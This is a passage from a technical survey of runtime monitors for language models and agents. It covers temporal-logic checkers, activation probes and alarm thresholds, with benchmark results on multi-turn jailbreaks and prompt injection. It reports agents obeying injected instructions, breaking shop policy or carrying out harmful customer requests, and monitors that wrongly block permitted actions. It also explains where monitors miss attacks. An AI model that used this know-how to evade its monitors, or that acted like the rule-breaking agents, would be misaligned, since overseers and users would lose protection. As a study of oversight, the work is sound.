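| Monitor | SafeDialBench, Chinese | SafeDialBench, English | SafeMTData |
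|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 98.4% / 2.8% | 96.9% / 10.7% | 90.7% / 3.6% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 62.7% / 3.0% | 47.5% / 1.8% | 58.3% / 6.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | 29.2% / 1.2% | 48.8% / 0.9% | 53.9% / 2.2% |
| BingoGuard-8B | 22.4% / 1.2% | 15.9% / 1.8% | 5.6% / 7.6% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 8.7% / 0.7% | 9.5% / 0.2% | 13.5% / 1.7% |

SafeMTData counts every attack as harmful, even if the model refuses at the end.

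The guard models were at a disadvantage because they saw one turn at a time and an alarm on any turn counted as an alarm on the whole conversation, whereas SpecGuard could use the history. SafeDream, a trained detector that keeps a running estimate across turns, comes much closer to SpecGuard's performance. Its developers report a 91.8% detection rate and a 6.6% false alarm rate on SafeDialBench, while SpecGuard averaged 97.6% and 6.7%.

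A cleaner test keeps the propositions fixed and changes only the formulas. The share that the same-turn formulas catch alone follows from the published counts:

| Test set | Four same-turn formulas | All ten formulas | Extra conversations caught | Extra false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 97% | 98% | 25 | 1 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 88% | 97% | 172 | 14 |
| SafeMTData | 80% | 91% | 184 | 5 |

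The formulas that connect two turns therefore catch many more attacks in English and add few false alarms. This is the most direct evidence so far that order helps a monitor of language models. But the same-turn formulas alone beat every guard model by a wide margin, so most of SpecGuard's lead must come from its propositions and its memory of the history.

The test conversations were also recorded in advance, so no attacker could adapt to SpecGuard. Someone who has read the handwritten matchers may find them easy to evade, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help attackers.

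The paper proves that the automata give exactly the same verdicts as the formulas and that later messages never change earlier steps. These proofs take the values of the propositions as given. The experiments report the accuracy of the final verdicts, but not how often each of the 15 propositions is right.

### TRAC: a language model labels, a formula judges

The monitor in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), works with any LTL formula. After each output, a labeller, which can be ordinary code or another language model, lists the propositions that are true. TRAC then applies formula progression. If the result is "true" or "false", TRAC reports that verdict and the steps at which the formula changed, so a reviewer can trace the cause. The same program can run live or check a log afterwards.

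TRAC's "true" and "false" verdicts are provably correct if the labeller reports every relevant proposition and never reports a wrong one. Like other monitors that rewrite formulas, TRAC may stay undecided even when a verdict is already certain.

Because real labellers make mistakes, the researchers added a version that restores the original formula after each verdict and continues monitoring. A single wrong label then no longer permanently determines the verdict, and the monitor can count repeated violations. But restoring the formula can lose information. In the reply about the head injury, for example, the rule G(danger → G ¬pay) fails at step 7, when the chatbot asks for payment. The monitor then restarts with no record of the danger at step 3, so it would not report a second request for payment at step 9.

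Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, warns about this problem and distinguishes attempted actions from their effects. A blocked action is still an attempt, so a monitor that treats every attempt as a permanent violation would go on to block harmless actions too. A better design checks each new action against the effects that have occurred, as SpecGuard does when it discards a withheld reply and keeps the earlier state.

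### Formulas against model judges

A company could also show the whole log to a language model and ask which rules the log breaks. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* compares the approaches using language-model agents that plan truck deliveries, cook in one text game and carry out science tasks in another. Typical rules were that package 3 must arrive before package 2, that the agent must examine an item right after taking it, and that it must measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

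They scored each method by F1, which is high only if the method finds most violations and most of its alarms are correct. TRAC with a language model as the labeller scored highest in all three settings. Even with a small labeller, it outscored the largest models acting as judges. The smallest labeller was Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The judges' weakness was mostly in following the rules over time. In one version of the test, the researchers gave them the correct propositions for every step, and this didn't reliably raise their scores. Labelling single steps was easier, though the difficulty varied by task:

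| Labeller | Truck deliveries | Cooking game | Science game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% correct | 87% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

A larger model hardly improved the labels for truck deliveries. Some of the errors may come from propositions that depend on earlier actions, such as whether a loading area is free.

The scoring probably favoured TRAC somewhat. The researchers generated the correct answers by running TRAC itself with perfect labels and restoring the formula after every verdict, while the judges read the rules in English. Where the English and the formula differed, the formula counted as correct, and a judge that flagged every repeated violation could lose points for the ones TRAC misses.

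A second experiment avoids most of these problems. Models read random traces with lines such as "Step 5: Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer" and judged whether event A occurred and event B followed later. The researchers increased the gap between the two events from 1 step to 1,000. Smaller models began to fail at gaps of about 10 steps, and their accuracy fell to near chance. The strongest models handled this rule well, but their accuracy also fell as the gap grew when the rule had 16 alternative sequences of events. Accuracy fell similarly when models had to check more rules at once or when each step contained more objects.

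Several of these judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models would probably do better. A judge with permission to run code could also write and run a small monitor. The reasons to use a formula would then be cost and repeatability, since a formula always gives the same verdict on the same labels. DynaGuard-8B, another kind of judge, was tested online, reading an agent's proposed actions and the company's policy, written in English. It let through violations in about a quarter of retail tasks.

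### Predicting a violation and stepping in

TRAC can also estimate the risk of a violation that has not happened yet. It has the model write several possible continuations, runs the monitor on each, and counts how many break the rule:

risk ≈ continuations with a violation / all sampled continuations

Suppose the software samples ten three-sentence continuations after step 6 of the head injury reply, and four of them contain a request for payment. The estimated risk is then 0.4. If the company has set a threshold of 0.3, the software intervenes before step 7.

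The researchers tested three interventions, looking three steps ahead:

- **Resampling:** the model writes five versions of the next output, and the software keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **Prompting:** the software translates the remaining formula into English and adds it to the prompt as a reminder.
- **Switching:** another copy of the model, with instructions to follow the rules and no instructions about the task, writes the next output.

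In every combination of model and task, at least one of the three interventions lowered the violation rate, and the agents still did about as well at their tasks. No single intervention worked best in all combinations.

The estimate is unreliable for rare violations. If 1 continuation in 100 breaks the rule, ten samples will contain no violation about 90% of the time. Sampling also multiplies the amount of text the model has to write. The sampled steps leave out any new input, which is unrealistic in a chat where the user may reply at any moment.

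### Agent-C: checking tool calls before they run

For an agent that can issue refunds, the most important events are its tool calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks each call before it takes effect. One rule for a shop's agent is that it must identify a customer before it opens that customer's order. In first-order temporal logic, this is

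G ∀o:open. once identified(owner(o))

Developers write rules in Agent-C's own language. Its predicate Before requires one call to precede another, and After requires some call to follow. Other predicates cover single calls and sequences. Rules can refer to the arguments and results of calls, and to records such as who owns an order.

Suppose a customer asks about a camera and the model immediately tries to open the order:

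1. The model writes the tool's name and the order number.
2. Agent-C looks up the order's owner and adds the proposed call to the trace.
3. It translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic and asks a solver, Z3, whether any continuation could satisfy the rules.
4. No continuation can, because the agent has not identified the owner. Agent-C deletes the call and has the model write another one.
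5. The model looks the customer up by email, which the rules allow.

With open models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the call and resample. Companies such as OpenAI don't give access to all the token probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to prompt again from the beginning.

Kamath and colleagues prove that the rules remain satisfiable after every call Agent-C accepts. Questions like the one in step 3 are undecidable in general, but the proof still holds because Agent-C accepts a call only if the solver finds that a continuation exists. If the solver runs out of time, Agent-C rejects the call, which may block a permissible action.

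Rules that require a later call are harder to enforce. Agent-C can keep a session from counting as properly finished while a required call is missing, but it can't make the model produce that call. Similarly, the monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) blocks an action only when a violation is permanent, so a missing follow-up becomes a failure when the session ends.

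### What "safety" means in Agent-C's results

The main test used 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which another language model plays the customer. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules, and utility is the share in which it also completed the task.

| Agent | Guardrail | Retail: conformance | Retail: utility | Airline: conformance | Airline: utility |
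|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 69% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93% | 77% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | none | 92% | 71% | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 100% | 43% |

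With AgentSpec, which checks each action against hand-written rules, the agent had slightly higher utility on the airline tasks but broke the policy in about a fifth of them. Part of Agent-C's gain in utility comes from counting a task as a failure if the agent breaks the rules while completing it. Agent-C also increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds without a guardrail to 480 seconds.

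Kamath and colleagues also wrote 34 tasks in which the customer tries to make the agent break the rules, for instance by asking for a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the retail tasks without a guardrail, but no model carried out any harmful requests with Agent-C.

They call this "perfect safety", meaning 100% conformance and 0% harm. The harm score counts only tasks in which the agent broke the policy, so 100% conformance guarantees 0% harm. Conformance covers only the rules about tool calls, so an agent that insulted a customer or made up a refund deadline could still score 100%.

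Some rules also rest on weaker evidence than others. The shop's policy requires the customer's consent before certain changes, so the researchers added a tool that the agent calls to record consent. The logic can require this call before a refund, but if the agent mistakes "maybe later" for a yes and makes the call, the rule counts as satisfied.

### LeanGuard and the text that tool monitors miss

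LeanGuard also checks tool calls, using the past-time operators "previous", "once" and "since". Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (*LEANGUARD*, 2026) wrote its evaluator in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs, and proved that the evaluator returns "true" exactly when the formula is true. The proof covers the code that runs as well as the algorithm on paper. In tests with five Qwen models on a successor to τ-bench, agents made at least 33 calls that the rules forbid when they had no guard, and none with LeanGuard.

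On a benchmark of attacks that try to hijack the agent, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But it allowed almost no changes to records in that test, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely need such changes, their success rate stayed at about 75%.

LeanGuard failed to stop most attacks that do harm through the text of the agent's reply. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 30.2% of tasks with the guard and 41.0% without it. A tool monitor can't detect a threat or dangerous medical advice that the agent writes to the user. Concept detectors could catch such text if they are accurate enough.

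### From exact events to estimated ones

If activation detectors supplied the propositions, the checking algorithms and LeanGuard's proof would carry over unchanged, but the guarantees about behaviour would not. Agent-C has an exact record of which tools the agent called, whereas a threat detector only estimates whether the agent made a threat.

Ferrando proves that a monitor can answer a question exactly from its observations if and only if no two possible runs give the same observations but different answers. For example, an order number and a customer number are enough to decide whether the agent opened the right order. But a promise never to charge money and a real request for payment may set off the pay detector at the same steps, and then no formula that reads only those detections can judge both replies correctly.

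Estimated events also weaken enforcement by resampling. Suppose a detector misses 10% of threats, never raises a false alarm, and makes its errors independently on each draft. The software rejects drafts until one passes:

| Threats among 100 drafts | Threats that pass | Harmless drafts that pass | Threats among the replies shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 80 | 2.4% |
| 90 | 9 | 10 | 47% |

In the second row, nearly half of the drafts that pass are threats the detector missed. Agent-C doesn't have this problem, because it reads every proposed call exactly and never mistakes a forbidden call for an allowed one. With a fallible detector, the software would do better to stop after a few rejections and give a prepared reply.

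TRAC's results are more encouraging, since it beat the judges even though its labels were imperfect. But its agents took one action per step, and the labeller read each action as text. Four detectors that label every token of a 1,000-token reply produce 4,000 labels, and 80 would be wrong even at 98% accuracy. TRAC's prediction method may suit activation detectors better, since the model already computes activations as it writes the sampled continuations.

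### From turns to tokens

SpecGuard's formulas would need changes before they could run on tokens. In F(H ∧ X G), the operator X means "at the next turn." With one token per step, the formula would require a harmful objective at one token and detailed help at the next, which is useless for monitoring a conversation.

The simplest remedy is to treat "harmful objective" as true for a turn if its detector fires at any token of the user's message, and "procedural detail" as true if its detector fires anywhere in the reply. SpecGuard's automata could then run unchanged. But a long reply gives each detector many chances to misfire. If a detector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false detection at each token, independently of the other tokens, it will wrongly mark about 26% of 300-token replies. Requiring several detections would reduce these errors but could miss a short harmful passage.

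Waiting for the whole turn also delays the alarm. This delay is acceptable for SpecGuard, which holds back the complete reply. A chatbot that shows each token as it is generated would need a monitor that updates its turn-level propositions as the reply grows. This is difficult for the proposition "effective refusal" because a reply may begin with a few forbidden details and refuse in its last sentence. A pattern that requires the absence of a refusal can therefore be true halfway through the reply and false at the end.

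Rules that mix detectors with tool calls would avoid some of these problems. If the debt collection agent sent its bills through a tool, the monitor would have an exact record of each bill. To enforce the rule against billing a threatened customer, it would need activations only to detect the threat. The software could hold the bill while it checks, as Agent-C does with a refund. LeanGuard refuses a call when it lacks the evidence to decide. Similarly, if the threat score is uncertain, a monitor could hold the bill until a person has read the earlier message.

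## Measurements of detector signals during generation

A temporal formula relies on each proposition becoming true when its concept begins and false when the concept ends. In the proofs about unreliable detectors, any other label counts as a corrupted or lost step. Measurements on real models suggest that such steps are common when a monitor thresholds each token's score separately.

### How a probe's score moves while a model reasons

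Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) ran probes at every token of this reasoning in seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used four datasets of potentially harmful requests and two of mathematics problems. The probes had to predict whether the answer would be harmful or wrong before the model wrote it. In 3% to 12% of cases, the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful, so reading the reasoning as text is not always enough.

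They compared three ways of computing the score. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one:

| Score at each token | Average AUROC for harm | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|
| from the current token only | 0.720 | swings between extremes |
| from the average of all tokens so far | 0.913 | smooth, but reacts less as the text grows |
| from the largest values so far | 0.925 | stable |

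On a scale from 0 to 1, the score from the current token alone changed by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens. With a threshold of 0.5, a proposition based on this score could switch between true and false many times in one sentence.

For the third score, the probe turns each activation into a new vector and keeps each entry's largest value so far. This works well for predicting the answer, but the score is questionable as a proposition for the monitor. If the health chatbot mentions a danger at token 50, the high values from that token are still there at token 5,000. The score can fall, because the probe's last layer may give some entries a negative weight, but it won't necessarily fall when the concept ends. The monitor's propositions should describe the present, because its "once" operator already covers the past.

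Chrabąszcz and colleagues call the sequence of scores a trajectory and describe it with six groups of features:

- overall statistics, such as the mean, maximum and variance
- trends, including how far the score drops from a peak and recovers
- differences between the first, middle and last third of the reasoning
- jumps where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins
- peaks, the length of high stretches, and how often the score crosses its mean
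- the position of the maximum, and ratios between values

A second classifier predicts the outcome from these features. The table shows its gain over one score for the whole text:

| Test | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Harm, where the single score was below 0.70 (34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data) | +0.217 |
| Mathematics, on a type of problem left out of training | +0.063 |
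| Mathematics, trained on one dataset and tested on the other, Llama and Qwen models | no gain |

The largest gain calls for caution because a few of those single scores were worse than guessing. With one Gemma model, a probe trained on WildGuardMix had an AUROC of 0.307 on another dataset, Aegis. Reversing its score would give 0.693. The trajectory classifier reached 0.802, or 0.933 when trained on labelled Aegis examples. At a 5% false alarm rate, both methods caught about 40% of the harmful answers that followed safe-looking reasoning, where a probe is most needed, with no significant difference between them.

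The useful features differed by task. For harm, the most useful features described where the score ended up, such as the last value compared with the maximum. When the model was going to answer safely, the harm score fell after the reasoning began. A past-time formula could express roughly this pattern as "once harm, but not now". For mathematics, fluctuation mattered more, and the first 5% of the reasoning was enough for a prediction nearly as good as the best one. Predictions of harm kept improving as the reasoning continued, so a time limit that suits one concept may be too short for another.

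These models generated the reasoning themselves, which makes the results more relevant to live monitoring than tests on dialogues that another model wrote. But each label covers a whole answer, so the study can't show whether the score rises and falls at the right tokens. Some features, such as the comparison of thirds, also require the length of the reasoning, which isn't known until the reasoning ends.

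### Most of a passage looks like background

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, used labels for individual tokens to compare scores on tokens that belong to a concept with scores on background tokens, which come from samples without the concept. On a set of photographs, whose patches the model processes as tokens, only about 40% of the concept's tokens scored above the threshold that 2% of background tokens exceeded, even at the best layer. Scores for joy in text overlapped with the background in a similar way.

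A threat detector that behaved like this would fire on about 8 tokens of a 20-token threat and about 6 tokens of a harmless 300-token reply.

A few tokens stand out much more clearly. Goldberg and colleagues call them SuperActivators and trace them to attention. They prove that when an attention head both reads and writes a concept's direction, it widens the gaps between the tokens' scores. If a few tokens already score far above the rest, the gaps at the top grow fastest.

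To decide whether a sample contains a concept at all, they therefore looked only at its highest-scoring token. On text, this gave better F1 scores than the alternatives, with Llama-3.2-11B and linear probes:

| Dataset | Highest token | Average of all tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE, argumentative essays | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| GoEmotions, emotions in short texts | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

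For most concepts, detection worked best when only the top 5% to 10% of the concept's tokens passed the threshold. In a 40-token threat, that is two to four tokens. Results with SAE features, however, hardly depended on this share.

The right threshold depends on the operator. "Once threat" and G ¬threat need only one detection per threat, so a high threshold suits them. A formula that requires a concept to hold at every token of a passage would almost always fail at that threshold, but with a lower one the detector also fires on background tokens. A company may need to define two propositions from one detector, each with its own threshold.

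Someone still has to choose the numbers. Goldberg and colleagues picked the threshold with the best F1 on labelled examples. A simpler rule, which lets through the top 10% of the concept's tokens, still beat the strongest alternative on seven of eight datasets. F1 ignores delay, however. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, who monitor a robot's control model with linear probes, include it in their objective:

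false positive rate + λ × average detection time

λ sets the penalty for delay. A lower threshold usually gives earlier alarms but more false ones. The average delay covers only the failures that the monitor catches, so a threshold that misses the slow failures could appear to detect failures quickly. A company using this formula should also count missed failures.

### Features trained to persist

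Part of the flicker in SAE features comes from the training objective. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard objective amounts to assuming that the features at one token are independent of those at every other token. But in real activations, the previous 500 tokens' activations can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation.

They also prove that an SAE limited to too few features at once must sometimes describe two nearly identical activations with different features. For example, an SAE that keeps the 20 strongest features switches one off when it drops from 20th place to 21st, even if the concept is still present. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens to any particular feature.

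Two newer designs train features to stay active across many tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) reserves a fifth of the features for content that changes slowly, and trains them to stay similar between neighbouring tokens and differ between texts. When the researchers joined four unrelated texts, the strongest features switched on and off clearly at the boundaries, although some stayed active into the next text. A danger feature that stayed active in this way would make the chatbot's monitor forbid payment requests after the conversation had moved to another subject.

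Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature learn its own memory. If a(t) is the feature's activation at token t, its state is

h(t) = λ h(t − 1) + (1 − λ) a(t)

which is an exponential moving average. With λ = 0.9, the state halves about every 7 tokens after the feature stops firing, and with λ = 0.99 about every 69. Most features learned a short memory and a few a long one.

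Both papers measure smoothness by the largest jump each feature makes between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. Lower numbers mean steadier features. Luo and colleagues report these results for Gemma-2-2B, where BatchTopK and Matryoshka are two standard kinds of SAE:

| SAE | All features | Slow features | Fast features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.14 | | | 0.73 |
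| Matryoshka | 0.15 | | | 0.72 |
| Temporal | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Persistent | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

The average feature is hardly steadier than before. The improvement is in the slow features, which for the Persistent SAE are only the 1% with the longest memory. Their smoothness is also partly a result of the averaging, since the measurement uses the averaged state.

The evidence for Temporal SAEs is mixed. On the small model Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues found the slow features steadier than the fast ones, with scores of 0.09 and 0.17 (lower is steadier). Luo and colleagues trained their own version on the same model and found the opposite, with 0.18 for the slow features and 0.11 for the fast ones.

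The long memory did help with prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Luo and colleagues replayed an agent's records through Gemma-2-2B, trained a probe on the last token of the suspicious text, and applied the same probe up to 350 tokens later. The probe still detected a signal when it used slow features, but its performance fell towards chance with fast ones.

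A temporal monitor can already do this with the "once" operator, though, which needs only one correct detection at the injected text. The states also need a new threshold, because about 400 to 500 of them are above zero at any token, compared with about 20 active features in a standard SAE. The test "this feature is not zero" would therefore stay true long after the concept had gone.

### One low score breaks an "until"

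Suppose the company wants the health chatbot to keep warning a user in danger until it offers help, with no reassuring remarks in between. It adds a detector called warn and checks warn U help from the first token of the warning. Both thresholds are 0.5:

| Token | warn score | help score | warn | help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. This | 0.64 | 0.03 | yes | no |
| 2. could | 0.72 | 0.05 | yes | no |
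| 3. be | 0.68 | 0.04 | yes | no |
| 4. a | 0.44 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 5. bleed | 0.91 | 0.10 | yes | no |
| 6. , | 0.70 | 0.12 | yes | no |
| 7. so | 0.58 | 0.31 | yes | no |
| 8. call | 0.35 | 0.88 | no | yes |

The reply does what the company wants, but neither proposition is true at token 4, so the formula becomes permanently false, even though the offer of help comes four tokens later. Such gaps are more likely in longer passages. If a detector has an independent 1% chance of missing each token, it will detect every token of a 100-token warning only 37% of the time.

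**Smoothing.** The average of the last three warn scores at token 4 is 0.61, so the proposition stays true. But if the monitor also smooths the help scores, their average at token 8 is 0.44, and the offer registers one token late. Stronger smoothing delays detection further. With an exponential average and λ = 0.9, a score that jumps from 0 to 1 needs seven tokens to pass 0.5. A payment request that sets off its detector for three tokens would reach 0.27 and never register. The average must also exclude later tokens, which could otherwise change earlier labels.

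With separate on and off thresholds, the proposition becomes true when the score rises above 0.6 and false only when it drops below 0.3. Between the two thresholds, it keeps its previous value, so the 0.44 at token 4 does not change it. The drawback is that a score lingering at 0.35 at the end of the warning keeps the proposition true. A drop to 0.1 would still violate the formula.

If each step is a sentence, and one token above the threshold makes the proposition true for the whole sentence, short gaps within the sentence disappear. The monitor has to wait for the sentence to end, which takes 0.2 seconds for 20 tokens at 100 tokens a second. It also loses the order of events within the sentence. In this example, warn and help would be true at the same step, so the formula would hold even if the help had come first.

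A different formula can tolerate gaps in detection within a passage. The earlier rule that the reply must not end before the model has offered help, G(danger → (¬end W help)), needs only one detection of danger and one of help. A rule such as G(pay → X help), which requires help at the very next token, should replace X with a time limit, for instance 20 tokens. Avoiding X is not always enough, since warn U help contains no X but still fails if the detector misses warn at any token before help.

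| Remedy | Delay at the start | Delay at the end | What the monitor loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three tokens | 1 token | 1 token | events of one token |
| Exponential average, λ = 0.9 | 6 tokens | 6 tokens | events shorter than 7 tokens |
| On at 0.6, off at 0.3 | none for a sharp rise | until the score is below 0.3 | a prompt end |
| Sentence-sized steps | rest of the sentence | up to a sentence | order within the sentence |
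| A formula that needs single detections | none | none | the demand that a concept lasts |

The delays for the two averages assume that the score jumps between 0 and 1. For this rule, a company could use separate on and off thresholds for the warn detector, which has to stay on, and leave the help detector unsmoothed.

### Signal temporal logic

A yes/no proposition hides how narrowly token 4 failed. Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, applies the temporal operators to the scores themselves and returns a margin. A positive margin means that the formula holds, and a negative one that it fails. *Confidence over Time* gives the standard definitions:

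- The margin of "score at least c" at one step is the score minus c.
- The margin of "always" is the smallest margin over the steps in question.
- The margin of "eventually" is the largest.

For "warn is always at least 0.5" over tokens 1 to 7, the margins are 0.14, 0.22, 0.18, −0.06, 0.41, 0.20 and 0.08. The smallest is −0.06, so the formula fails by 0.06. For "help is eventually at least 0.5" over all eight tokens, the largest margin is 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38, at token 8. The margin of warn U help is the smaller of the two, −0.06.

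The company could stop the model when a margin is below −0.3 and only log the reply when the margin is between −0.3 and 0. But "always" depends on the single worst token, so the margin measures a dropout without correcting for it. As the model writes, the margin of "always" can't rise and that of "eventually" can't fall. Margins from two detectors are comparable only if their scores mean the same thing, and training the probes separately doesn't ensure that.

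Two studies have applied this logic to language models, using the model's confidence in each step of its reasoning. In *Temporalizing Confidence*, Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen-7B on 1,296 versions of multiple-choice mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam. Their three formulas require, respectively, that confidence eventually passes a threshold, never drops sharply, and never changes sharply in either direction. They use the margin, with negative values set to zero, as the confidence in the answer. They also tried four ways of smoothing the signal first, such as limiting how far confidence can rise above its earlier minimum.

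They measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is right on 60% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 0.3.

| Source of confidence | Single score | Average over steps | Best standard correction | Best temporal formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.324 | 0.141 | 0.139 | 0.114 |
| The model's rating of its own answer | 0.692 | 0.542 | 0.095 | 0.076 |
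| Internal consistency | 0.694 | 0.603 | 0.173 | 0.056 |

The last column favours the formulas because it shows the best of 15 combinations of formula and smoothing. For token probabilities, smoothing and then averaging without a formula did even better, at 0.107. Mao and colleagues also chose the formulas' thresholds using labelled examples, which plain averaging doesn't use, so comparing the formulas with the standard corrections is fairer.

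*Confidence over Time* learns its formulas from data instead. It starts from 14 templates, such as "confidence is high at the end", and combines those that best separate right answers from wrong ones. A small network then sets the thresholds for each question. Each cell gives the calibration error of the average token probability, then that of the formulas:

| Model | Science questions | Causal reasoning | Exam mathematics | Mixed hard tasks |
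|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.055 / 0.005 | 0.200 / 0.035 | 0.150 / 0.109 | 0.339 / 0.052 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.396 / 0.048 | 0.127 / 0.018 | 0.153 / 0.131 | 0.209 / 0.039 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.546 / 0.054 | 0.402 / 0.009 | 0.550 / 0.103 | 0.510 / 0.012 |

The formulas for wrong answers were similar across tasks, but the best thresholds varied a lot between questions. If concept detectors behave the same way, one fixed threshold per concept may not be enough.

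A method can be well calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For example, a method that gives every answer the model's average accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to check. In a comparison of different numbers of formulas, the best AUROC in *Confidence over Time* was 0.617, not far above the 0.5 of guessing. Mao and colleagues' best formulas had Brier scores (the average squared error of the confidence) between 0.218 and 0.238, not much better than the 0.25 of a constant 50% confidence.

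Confidence also differs from a concept detector's score. A token's probability comes from the model's output and measures how strongly the model expected that token, whatever the token is about. "Please enter your card details" is a payment request whether the model writes it with 99% confidence or 40%. Confidence is also easier to test, because each exam question has a known answer, whereas testing a threat detector requires people to mark where each threat begins and ends.

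*Confidence over Time* includes one competing method that reads internal states, but the results published for that method can't be right. On the mixed tasks with Gemma, its calibration error is 0.995 and its Brier score is 0.001, yet a calibration error that large would force the Brier score close to 1. The comparison therefore gives no reliable evidence on whether activations or output probabilities are the better signal.

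## Measurements of false alarms and missed cases

AUROC summarises how well a detector ranks cases over all possible thresholds, but a monitor in use has only one threshold. Suppose a detector scores 100 harmless conversations, and every harmful conversation scores above 92 of them and below the other eight. Its AUROC is 0.92. If the monitor's operator accepts false alarms on at most five of the 100, the threshold has to be above 95 of the harmless scores. It is then also above every harmful score, so the monitor misses every harmful conversation.

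De Negri and colleagues criticise AUROC for ignoring when an alarm comes. They demonstrated this using probes for repetitive loops, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. They altered the probes' scores in two ways that kept each response's highest score and therefore the AUROC. About 95% of the first alarms came before the loop when they shuffled the scores within each response, compared with 1% to 2% when they deleted all but the highest score.

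### Four monitors tested as alarms

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether activation monitors work as alarms in four settings. The monitors had to predict:

- whether a user's request is high-stakes
- whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it writes anything
- whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will obey an attacker's instruction that it has just read in a tool's output (AgentDojo)
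- whether a web agent will fail a task in customer management software (ST-WebAgentBench)

In each setting, one monitor used text, one used activations and one combined both. Gao set the thresholds on harmless cases that had played no part in training, aiming for false alarms on at most 5% or 10% of harmless cases, and kept them fixed for the test. The first three settings gave these results:

| Setting | Monitor uses | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
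|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
| | activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| | both | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% | 11.8% | 74% |
| | activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| | both | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
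| | activations | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| | both | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |

Adding activations to the text monitor helped in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, it raised the share of high-stakes requests caught from 38% to 64%, and the share of refusals caught from 61% to 72%. The gain for refusals is more convincing, because the text monitor there included forecasts from a larger language model, while the one for high-stakes requests used only word features. About a fifth of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain on the rest was still 8 percentage points. No monitor met the standard Gao had set in advance, which was to catch 80% of cases at both limits.

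Results on AgentDojo were much worse. Each case pairs one task with one attack, and the agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the alarm went off on at least one attempt in which the agent ignored the attack, and as caught if it went off on at least one attempt in which the agent obeyed. A secondary monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. The AUROC compares single attempts, while the detection result counts cases, so the AUROC does not measure how well the alarm performed.

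Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases and therefore labels the test insufficiently supported. The shortfall does little to explain the monitors' poor results. The main activation monitor caught 2 of the 38, and the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from 0.6% to 17.8%. The more important limits are that the test covers one type of attack and one layer of one small model, and that the results depend on the ten attempts. When Gao counted only the first attempt, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 cases at the 5% limit. A company whose agent tries each task once would need its own test.

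An exploratory result shows that AUROC can fall when detection improves. Gao trained a refusal probe to rank well only where the false alarm rate is below 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the probe caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. The test results were already known when Gao tried this, and a similar attempt for the 5% limit made detection worse.

### How false alarms add up

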